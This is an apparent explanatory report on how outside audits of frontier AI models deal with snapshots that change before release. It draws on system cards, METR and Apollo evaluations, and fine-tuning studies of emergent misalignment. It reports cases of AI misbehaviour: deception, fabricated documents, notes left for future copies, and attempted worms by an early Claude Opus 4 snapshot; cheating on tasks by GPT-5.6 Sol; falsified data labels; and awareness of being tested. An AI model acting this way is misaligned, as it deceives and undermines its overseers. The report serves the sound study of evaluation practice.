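# Auditing Fixed AI Model Snapshots and Models Patched During the Audit

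## What is being audited, and what does it mean to freeze it?

An audit of an AI model is an evaluation by a party other than its developer that ends in a reported conclusion. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic invite outside auditors to look for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak protections, usually in the last weeks before a launch. The developer is often still correcting the model during those weeks, and continues to change it after release. The audit report may therefore describe a different version from the one the public uses. Whether the difference matters depends on what changed and what the auditor claimed.

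### From training run to product

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input text into output. The developer sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, work through problems, use software tools and refuse harmful requests. The training software saves the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A snapshot is a checkpoint that the developer fixes and labels so that a tester can return to exactly the same version later. Late in post-training, the developer chooses a release candidate, the version it intends to release unless testing gives a reason not to. Release usually means putting the weights behind a service, either a chat application or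 an API (application programming interface) through which other companies' software sends requests.

The developer's own staff test the model throughout. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes two steps. A capability assessment tests whether the model can do something dangerous enough to cross a threshold. If it can, the developer adds protections and then assesses whether they work. Outsiders may join at either step. Some work for government bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Others come from private organisations such as METR, which measures how well models work autonomously, Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology.

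External evaluators seldom get much time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In the same article, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the developer decides on release, and each fix produces another version of the model.

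### The layers of a deployed system

Users reach the weights only through layers of other software. In this report, "configuration" means everything besides the weights that shapes the model's behaviour. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses the word more broadly to include the weights. A developer can change most of these layers without changing the others.

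| Layer | What it does | A change that could move a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn input text into output | The developer trains the model further |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's text | A new line asks for short answers |
| Filters | Block or flag inputs and outputs, using separate classifiers | The developer lowers the score at which a filter blocks |
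| Tools and harness | Let the model search, run code and work through long tasks | The harness begins to retry failed steps |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Control how randomly the service picks each word and how long the model reasons | Default reasoning effort drops from high to medium |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory | A hosting company serves the same model in fewer bits |
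| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models or servers | Simple questions start going to a smaller model |

The boundaries between layers are not always clear. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) classes quantisation as a change to the model itself. This is reasonable, since quantisation rewrites the stored numbers, even without any training. The paper puts differences between surfaces in a separate category, such as when a chat application and an API use the same model name but behave differently. It also notes that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model layer, while many changes happen in the layers around it.

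Some of those layers matter far more than others. Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking group, found that switching only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. When it varied the prompt and sampling temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on 198 difficult science questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance. Epoch AI also found that one host never received the correct reasoning-effort setting from the intermediary that relayed requests, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

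Freezing the weights is not enough to keep the audited system fixed. Suppose an auditor sends a chemistry assistant called Beaker the same 200 requests for dangerous synthesis advice each day. On Monday, Beaker answers 30 of them. On Tuesday, the developer tightens the output filter, and Beaker answers 6. On Wednesday, the developer connects a search engine, and Beaker answers 41 because it starts to paraphrase web pages in wording that the filter misses. The weights are identical on all three days, so an auditor who required only frozen weights would have three failure rates for what the developer could truthfully call the same model.

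### Four kinds of patch

A patch is any change a developer makes to correct a model's behaviour, whether by further training or by altering the configuration. An auditor could notice different things depending on which part of the system the patch changes.

Further training changes the model's weights, so it can affect any of the model's behavior, including results on tests unrelated to the fault the developer meant to fix. The auditor may see new phrasing in answers to ordinary questions, or scores that drift on several tests at once. Access to log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each next word is, would reveal shifts too small to change the text of an answer. Charnock and colleagues place that access a level above the ordinary arrangement, in which the auditor can only send prompts and read replies.

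A new filter causes a more distinct change. The system starts refusing requests on one subject, often in stock wording, while its answers on related subjects stay the same. If the auditor can switch the filter off, the old answers will return. Otherwise, retraining could explain the refusals equally well.

A prompt edit affects only the products that use that prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example. In April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing prompt lines to see what each one did, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. The same models were unaffected when used through the API,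 so an auditor testing them there would have noticed nothing. An auditor testing Claude Code itself might well have attributed a 3% drop to noise.

A serving change affects how the service runs the model. Providers often make these changes to increase speed or cut costs, and the model's behaviour changes as a side effect. Two more faults in the Claude Code episode came from serving changes. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to reduce delays. Later that month, it shipped a caching change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, making the model forgetful and repetitive. Because each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, together they looked like a vague general decline, which Anthropic could not at first reproduce through its own use and evaluations. The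 programmer and blogger Willison (2026) concluded that the problems came from the harness, not the models. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the caching bug even with full access to its own systems, so an outside auditor with four days would have had little chance of finding it.

Any of these changes is a silent update if the developer tells neither users nor auditors about it. Abraham and Bucknall add that the change must materially affect what users experience.

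### Frozen and rolling audits

In a frozen audit, the weights and the configuration stay unchanged from the first test to the last. The developer can keep a separate copy of the whole system for the auditor, with the prompt, filters, tools, settings and serving software unchanged, while its engineers continue to improve their own copy.

In a rolling audit, the developer may change the model during testing. OpenAI worked on Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its protections, in this way. OpenAI describes a programme of internal and external testing and remediation, with regression tests (repeats of earlier tests on the changed model) to check that jailbreaks from previous rounds no longer work. How much a rolling audit can establish depends heavily on how well it records which version was tested. If the developer provides a series of labelled snapshots,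 the auditor can match each result to a known version. If the auditor has only a model name and the model behind it changes, early and late results may describe different versions, and their average would not describe any one of them.

The auditor's setup has to stay fixed too. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, advises organisations to record the prompt, its version and the rules for scoring outcomes as carefully as the model, because otherwise a change in the measurement looks like a change in the model. For example, when METR expanded its set of tasks and moved them to new evaluation software, it reported the change and tested models again under the new setup.

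Freezing a model fixes what the auditor tests, but it doesn't establish which model the public gets. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if a later party can use the name of a system to identify the exact configuration the claim was about. Their typical auditor tests a model through a private pre-release API and then wants to know whether the public model is the same one. Answering that requires separate evidence.

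### What an audit may claim

Audits support three kinds of claims: what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitors and account controls) prevent harmful use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) instead divides claims into capability, safeguards and comparisons between models, and explicitly leaves claims about tendencies for later work. Comparisons require the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models.

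Capability claims depend mostly on the weights and on how hard the auditor tries. They concern what a determined user could get out of the model, so auditors often want a version that differs from the product, with its filters off or without the training that makes it refuse (a "helpful-only" model). The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that safety training hides abilities that even poorly equipped attackers can recover with jailbreaks or light retraining. OpenAI first ran Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. A new filter would not overturn that finding, but further training, a better harness or a larger budget could. In an AISI test of hacking skill that OpenAI's playbook cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens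 (fragments of words) improved results by up to 59%, and results were still rising at the larger budget.

Claims about tendencies, such as whether a model lies or does things nobody asked for, are harder to tie to a version. Refusal training and the system prompt help produce these tendencies, so a helpful-only model is a poor substitute for the product. Auditors also can't look for an upper limit by eliciting the behaviour as strongly as possible, as they try to do with capabilities. Small features of the setting may matter too. Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might block its deployment. It found signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison condition. The model still answered correctly. But if suspecting a test can affect behaviour, any edit to a prompt or harness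 that makes the setting look more or less like a test could change the result, even if the weights stay the same. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions from such results beyond the exact settings tested.

Claims about safeguards depend on every part of the system being tested, including the user's account. The Frontier Model Forum advises that adversarial testers work with representative safeguards in place, because a jailbreak that gets past one filter setting may fail against another. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can refuse more strictly for users flagged as high-risk, so two testers with different accounts may face different protections at the same time. Changing a single threshold can make a safeguard test result out of date.

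### The dilemma

Auditing a fixed version of a model gives a clear result that others can check, but that version may never be used. Longer audits increase this risk. Charnock and colleagues favour them because they give auditors time to build and debug proper tests, but concede that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. The audit itself can also make the report outdated, if the auditor finds a serious fault and the developer repairs it.

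Auditing a version that is still changing keeps the audit closer to the product and lets outsiders influence it while changes are easy to make, but the result is hard to state. Some developers have looked for a compromise in which they test a nearby snapshot in depth, then use automated measurements to confirm that the launch candidate does not differ much from it. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum judged these techniques not yet reliable.

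When a model changes, auditors have options between starting over and doing nothing. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that task definitions and scoring procedures often remain usable after an update, so a second round takes less work than the first. Claims about the model's outputs do not carry over after a material change, and a fast release schedule does not justify assuming that they do. The three sorts of claim also have to be tested at different times. Auditors can measure capability early, before the safeguards exist, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, many biosafety evaluations are run then. They can fully test safeguards only in their final configuration, which the developer completes last, when the auditor has the fewest days left. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly run the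 tests it needed to verify that GPT-5.5's final configuration worked.

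## How often does the audited version differ from the released one?

Evaluators have often tested a checkpoint that the developer later changed, and few published accounts describe a second outside test of the released version. The evidence is scattered across evaluators' own reports and system cards, the safety documents developers publish with new models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects many of the access times. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked only parts of it by hand, so individual figures may be wrong.

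The table covers twelve releases. A dash marks a point that the cards and reports behind it do not settle.

| Release | Outside evaluator and version tested | Access | Change before release | Outside test of the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | External red teamers: near-final checkpoint | – | Better at following instructions and formats | No. OpenAI ran some of its own tests on it |
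| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: earlier checkpoint | 7 days | – | – |
| o3, April 2025 | METR: – | 15 days or three weeks | – | –. OpenAI ran automated tests on launch candidates |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo: early snapshot | – | Anthropic reduced obedience to harmful system prompts | No repeat by Apollo reported |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR: first checkpoint four weeks before release | Three weeks of work | – | – |
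| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI: early snapshot | Under a week | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR: two checkpoints | Two weeks | Second checkpoint, then a bug notice | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo: two checkpoints | Under 12 days | – | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio: two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days | OpenAI repaired a fault in the safeguards | AISI could not verify it. OpenAI's external red teamers tested it |
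| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR: final checkpoint | – | None reported | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo: near-final version | 3 days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR: – | – | – | – |

METR confirmed in its own reports that it tested the final checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. No named evaluator has confirmed this in its own report for any of the other ten.

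### The o1 release

In December 2024 OpenAI released the full version of o1, a reasoning model it had previewed in September. Readers of the system card noticed that o1 scored below the preview on several of OpenAI's own tests. When the analyst Dylan Patel asked why, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of those tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. Roon said the released model beat the preview in every way that mattered, and blamed the pace of progress, which forced the company to write system cards increasingly often.

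In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had tested a weaker model, labelled the results "o1" and published them as the safety check on a stronger one. He asked the company which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later. He also thought OpenAI had not tried hard enough to draw out what the model could do. OpenAI conceded that its tests gave only a lower bound on capability, and Mowshowitz pointed out that a safety decision needs an upper bound.

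METR's part of the card makes his worry more concrete. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. A later checkpoint that follows instructions better could have fewer such failures, and so be more capable than the tests suggested.

In an edition of the card posted later that month, OpenAI specified which version each test had used. It had run its ordinary safety tests, such as those for refusals and jailbreaks, on the version released on 5 December. External red teaming (adversarial testing by outsiders) and the preparedness tests, which look for abilities that could lead to severe harm, had used the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI said the older results still applied because the base model had stayed the same and later training had brought only incremental improvements in following instructions and formats.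 Whether the results carry over depends on how much such training can change the results of dangerous-capability tests.

In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that tests often ran on earlier checkpoints. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were basically identical to the models it launched, but neither side had published a measurement of the difference.

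OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launching GPT-4, but miclchen notes that the system card doesn't state how long any of them had access. The length of the project therefore doesn't show that each expert had months with one version. For GPT-4o, red teamers worked from early March to late June 2024 on snapshots at different stages of training and safety work, and OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, before that testing ended.

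### METR's record with OpenAI

METR's evaluations are the best series for this comparison because they asked similar questions about one developer's models over several years. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the launch. For GPT-4.5, in February 2025, it had an earlier checkpoint for seven days. For o3, two months later, OpenAI reported that METR's work lasted 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. OpenAI's card for o3 says the company ran its own preparedness tests on early checkpoints during training, with a final automated sweep over the launch candidates. This takes less work than repeating every test, but the final sweep covers only tests that can run without people.

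METR had more time with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August and saw the model released on 7 August. Miclchen found no recent model with a longer documented window. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that the extra access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than before. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also credited OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Such answers can cover things that prompting would not reveal, including how OpenAI had trained the model.

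Microsoft's red team of more than 70 experts spent several weeks attacking multiple checkpoints of the same model. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so this was hardly an independent audit, but it does confirm that OpenAI was circulating more than one version during testing.

The most complete log is for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second one as final. The next day OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. All results in the published report date from after the bug notice, except those labeled as coming from the early checkpoint. In an evaluation lasting two weeks, METR therefore had about two days for the main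 runs before its preliminary report, and a week before publication.

The headline result was a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes: METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The uncertainty ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR still used the early checkpoint for some supporting evidence:

- three of the five attempts at each of two long programming projects, all of which failed;
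- 11 of the 31 transcripts from AI research tasks that it searched for signs of deliberate underperformance;
- the manual review of failed runs, in which it looked for tasks that were themselves broken.

After that review, METR removed seven flawed tasks and recalculated the later model's time horizon, which rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. Using an old checkpoint is reasonable here because a task's flaws don't depend on which version attempts it. The search for underperformance is more sensitive to the version, since further training could change whether and how a model hides its ability. METR labels these results, so readers can make this distinction. The log also shows that OpenAI told METR the version was "final", and that a complication arose within a day.

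In June 2026, METR had both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and one it calls "railfree", apparently a version without the usual restrictions. Testing the final checkpoint removed doubt about the version, but the model's cheating left a larger doubt about the results. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them. It regarded none of these as a robust measurement and relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

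Separate evaluators can end up testing different versions of the same model, as happened with GPT-5.5, released two months before Sol. SecureBio worked on two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April. AISI tested the cyber safeguards but, as already noted, could not verify their final configuration. According to Transformer, OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Outsiders therefore did test the final system, but OpenAI ran the campaigns and reported the result itself.

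### Apollo and the early Claude Opus 4

Apollo's audit of Claude Opus 4 is the best-known case of an outsider rejecting a version that never reached the public. Anthropic published the findings in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Apollo had tested an early snapshot for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals against the wishes of users or developers. Most of the tests gave the model a goal in its system prompt, told it to achieve that goal at all costs, and put it in a situation where deception would help.

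The snapshot deceived people more than any frontier model Apollo had studied. It took some opportunities to undermine its developers even without strong prompting, and often kept up a deception when questioned about it. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised Anthropic against deploying the snapshot, either publicly or inside the company.

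Anthropic attributed most of this to a fault it had found in its own testing. Early snapshots obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt far too readily, and Anthropic had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset meant to prevent that. After several rounds of corrections, Anthropic judged the fault largely fixed and reported that prompts like Apollo's generally did not produce especially harmful behaviour in the final model.

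That explanation is plausible, since Apollo's tests relied heavily on forceful system prompts. But the evidence that the repair worked came from Anthropic, and the card contains no second round of Apollo's scheming tests on the final model. Government institutes in the US and the UK also tested Opus 4 before release, but their tests covered chemical and biological weapons, hacking and autonomy, and would not settle whether the deception had gone. Apollo had warned that more evaluation would be necessary after any fix, because a lower rate of measured deception could mean that the model was better aligned or better at deceiving.

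The audit had an effect, since Apollo gave Anthropic a clear warning and Anthropic released a different version of Opus 4. Apollo's finding therefore does not describe the released model, and the audit did not clear that model either.

### Shorter access in 2025 and 2026

Later Claude releases left outside testers little time to test a second time. AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch, which Anthropic acknowledged in the system card was fairly short notice. AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November and tested for eight days, and the model came out on 24 November. If AISI had found a fault at the end of those eight days, Anthropic would have had only a few days to repair the model and have AISI check the repair, unless it delayed the launch.

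Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic provided a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. AISI had three working days with the same model, and the US centre had one week. Apollo's decision to decline was at least informative. It could instead have run its existing tests on whichever checkpoint it had and reported a low rate of bad behaviour, which many readers would have found reassuring.

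Anthropic's own checks could also mix versions. To look for deliberate underperformance in its dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from a pool that included two partially trained snapshots of Opus 4.6 as well as the final one, according to the card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Pooling makes sense for checking whether the capability results as a whole can be trusted, because some of them came from the earlier snapshots, but it gives weaker evidence about the final snapshot alone.

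OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the version Apollo tested as near-final and representative. Apollo had three days, including two with high-throughput access to a checkpoint whose reasoning it could read. In a simulated research task on model welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at the highest reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period. OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work does not list what changed between the near-final version and the release, so readers have to trust OpenAI's claim that the tested version was representative.

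Other evaluators had different kinds of access to Astra. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, used a checkpoint with safeguards enabled. It estimated that hidden instructions in web pages and other outside material would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol. AISI did not have time to finish testing whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks with tools. Because of a serving problem, the API also failed to return up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning on long simulated hacking tasks. AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring if it persisted in deployment.

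Much less information is available for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation dated 22 September 2026, the day of the launch, and describes it as a partnership. The entry does not identify the checkpoint or the length of access. The date is equally consistent with testing the final version and with testing an earlier one and publishing on launch day.

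### When published scores belong to another version

Benchmark scores have the same problem, usually with more obvious commercial motives. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the weights Meta offered for download. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also added the public version, which ranked around 32nd. Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores, but its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later said it had "fudged" the results, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

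The tested version of o1 was weaker than the released one, so its results could understate the danger. Testing overstated the quality of Llama 4 because the tested version was more appealing than the released one. A developer with an incentive to look both safe and capable could in principle gain from either kind of mismatch, which is one reason to ask which version produced each published result.

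Several of the figures OpenAI published for Astra in September 2026 changed within hours, for less obvious reasons. Forlini found the changes by comparing archived copies of the launch announcement.

| Figure | First archived copy, 3 September | Later that day | By the evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
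| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the scaffold (or harness) and the run, and that it had made corrections so that the numbers would reflect the available models. That would explain the smaller changes, but it is a poor explanation for a drop of nearly ten points in a rival's mathematics score. The ExploitBench figure changed because the higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol.

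Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or repeating an evaluation under different conditions to maximise the score. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI was less suspicious. He said the checkpoint, configuration, harness and grading are usually all still changing in the last days before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a number. The revisions did not all go in the same direction. Two Anthropic models gained on a health benchmark, and Astra's hallucination rate went back to the less flattering figure.

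The harness accounts for a much larger gap. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar games, and the foundation behind it ran Astra under two harnesses on launch day. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness. Many reports then compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The higher score is real, since developers can use the features behind it, but it describes Astra combined with a particular harness.

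Dated corrections make such changes easier to follow. According to the change log for the Astra card, OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on 22 September because of a misconfiguration in the earlier tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) has a similar log, which includes a correction of only a tenth of a point on one image-understanding test. Readers of the Astra launch announcement had to rely on Forlini's archived copies to see what had changed.

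### The limits of the record

This evidence is not enough to calculate what percentage of released models differ from the audited version. The table covers only the twelve releases with enough public detail to discuss, all from two companies. Miclchen's list includes only models with a stated or approximate access time, and outsiders tested many others for undisclosed periods. The only Google model on the list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access lasting "a number of weeks".

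Uneven disclosure can also make the more open developer look worse. A company that calls the tested checkpoint "near-final" reveals that it differed from the released model, while a company that says only that outsiders tested its model avoids criticism. METR's detailed log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max records two checkpoints and a bug within nine days. The other evaluations may have had fewer such problems, or their reports may have included less detail.

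Access times are also hard to compare. As miclchen cautions, an evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch may not spend all seven days testing it, and the figures mix calendar days, working days and periods of active work. Some evaluators bring finished tests that they can run in an afternoon, while others need time to build new ones, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6.

Different checkpoints may behave the same way. The record shows that versions changed, but it almost never includes results from the same outside test on both versions, which would show how much the change mattered. The released version is also not a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it evaluated at launch.

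## How much can a small update change a model's behaviour?

Training a model on a few thousand examples about one subject can change how it behaves on subjects the examples don't cover. Often it doesn't, and researchers disagree about how common the effect is. In controlled experiments, researchers train the model themselves, so they know exactly what changed, but they usually choose training data that no developer would use on purpose. Other researchers send the same questions to a commercial service months apart, which lets them observe changes that users encounter, although outsiders can only infer the cause.

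### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money or arguing for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and found it in several models, most strongly in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models.

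The controls suggest that the misalignment depended on the context of the insecure code as well as the code itself. GPT-4o did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or when trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a security class.

The rate of bad answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the widely quoted figure of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen before anyone saw the results, which makes it the better estimate.

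In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then tested whether the effect was limited to code. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance advised someone who needed money to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for a person checking the data to catch.

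Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the training answers about health were wrong, although for code it took three quarters. Wang and colleagues also measured activity inside the model and found a pattern linked to toxic characters in the text it had learned from. When they artificially strengthened that pattern in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in the misaligned versions, the bad behaviour receded. Their explanation is that bad advice fits a kind of character the model learned in pre-training, so training on the advice brings out the rest of the character too. The pattern grew noticeably stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the ordinary misalignment test.

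The change is also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave bad answers only 0.1% of the time. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that version still wrote insecure code, the original fault, more often than the one trained on secure code.

### How often the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models. They trained separate copies of each model on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. They then asked each copy to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would end the friendship when trained on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

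Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others did so with only one seed. An auditor could therefore reach different findings on two versions of a model trained with the same data and recipe but different seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein did reproduce the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points.

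The researchers also saved checkpoints during training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment. Misalignment then rose sharply over the remaining steps. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task learning. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, but it weakens the argument that a near-final checkpoint must behave like the final one, because the step 8 and final checkpoints came from the same short training run and the final one was much more misaligned.

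Other teams found the effect in more of their models. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned on each of three datasets (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports), even those that had started out better behaved. The data probably explains the difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from code to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became misaligned as well. Reckless medical advice is much closer than code to the test questions about harm and safety, so some of that increase is the models doing what they had learned to do.

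Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate those two effects in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls barely changed.

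The score expresses each increase as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse. If a model deceives in 50% of answers before training and 70% afterwards, the score is 0.4, because the rate rose 20 points out of a possible 50. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The weapons column covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

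| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Weapons | Change in general capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.024 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.053 | +0.6 |
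| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

An average across the eight behaviours is a poor summary because it can hide a large change in one of them. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed on seven but became much more deceptive. The models deceived in 46% to 70% of answers before training, so Gemma-4-31B's deception score of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of between 13 and 23 percentage points.

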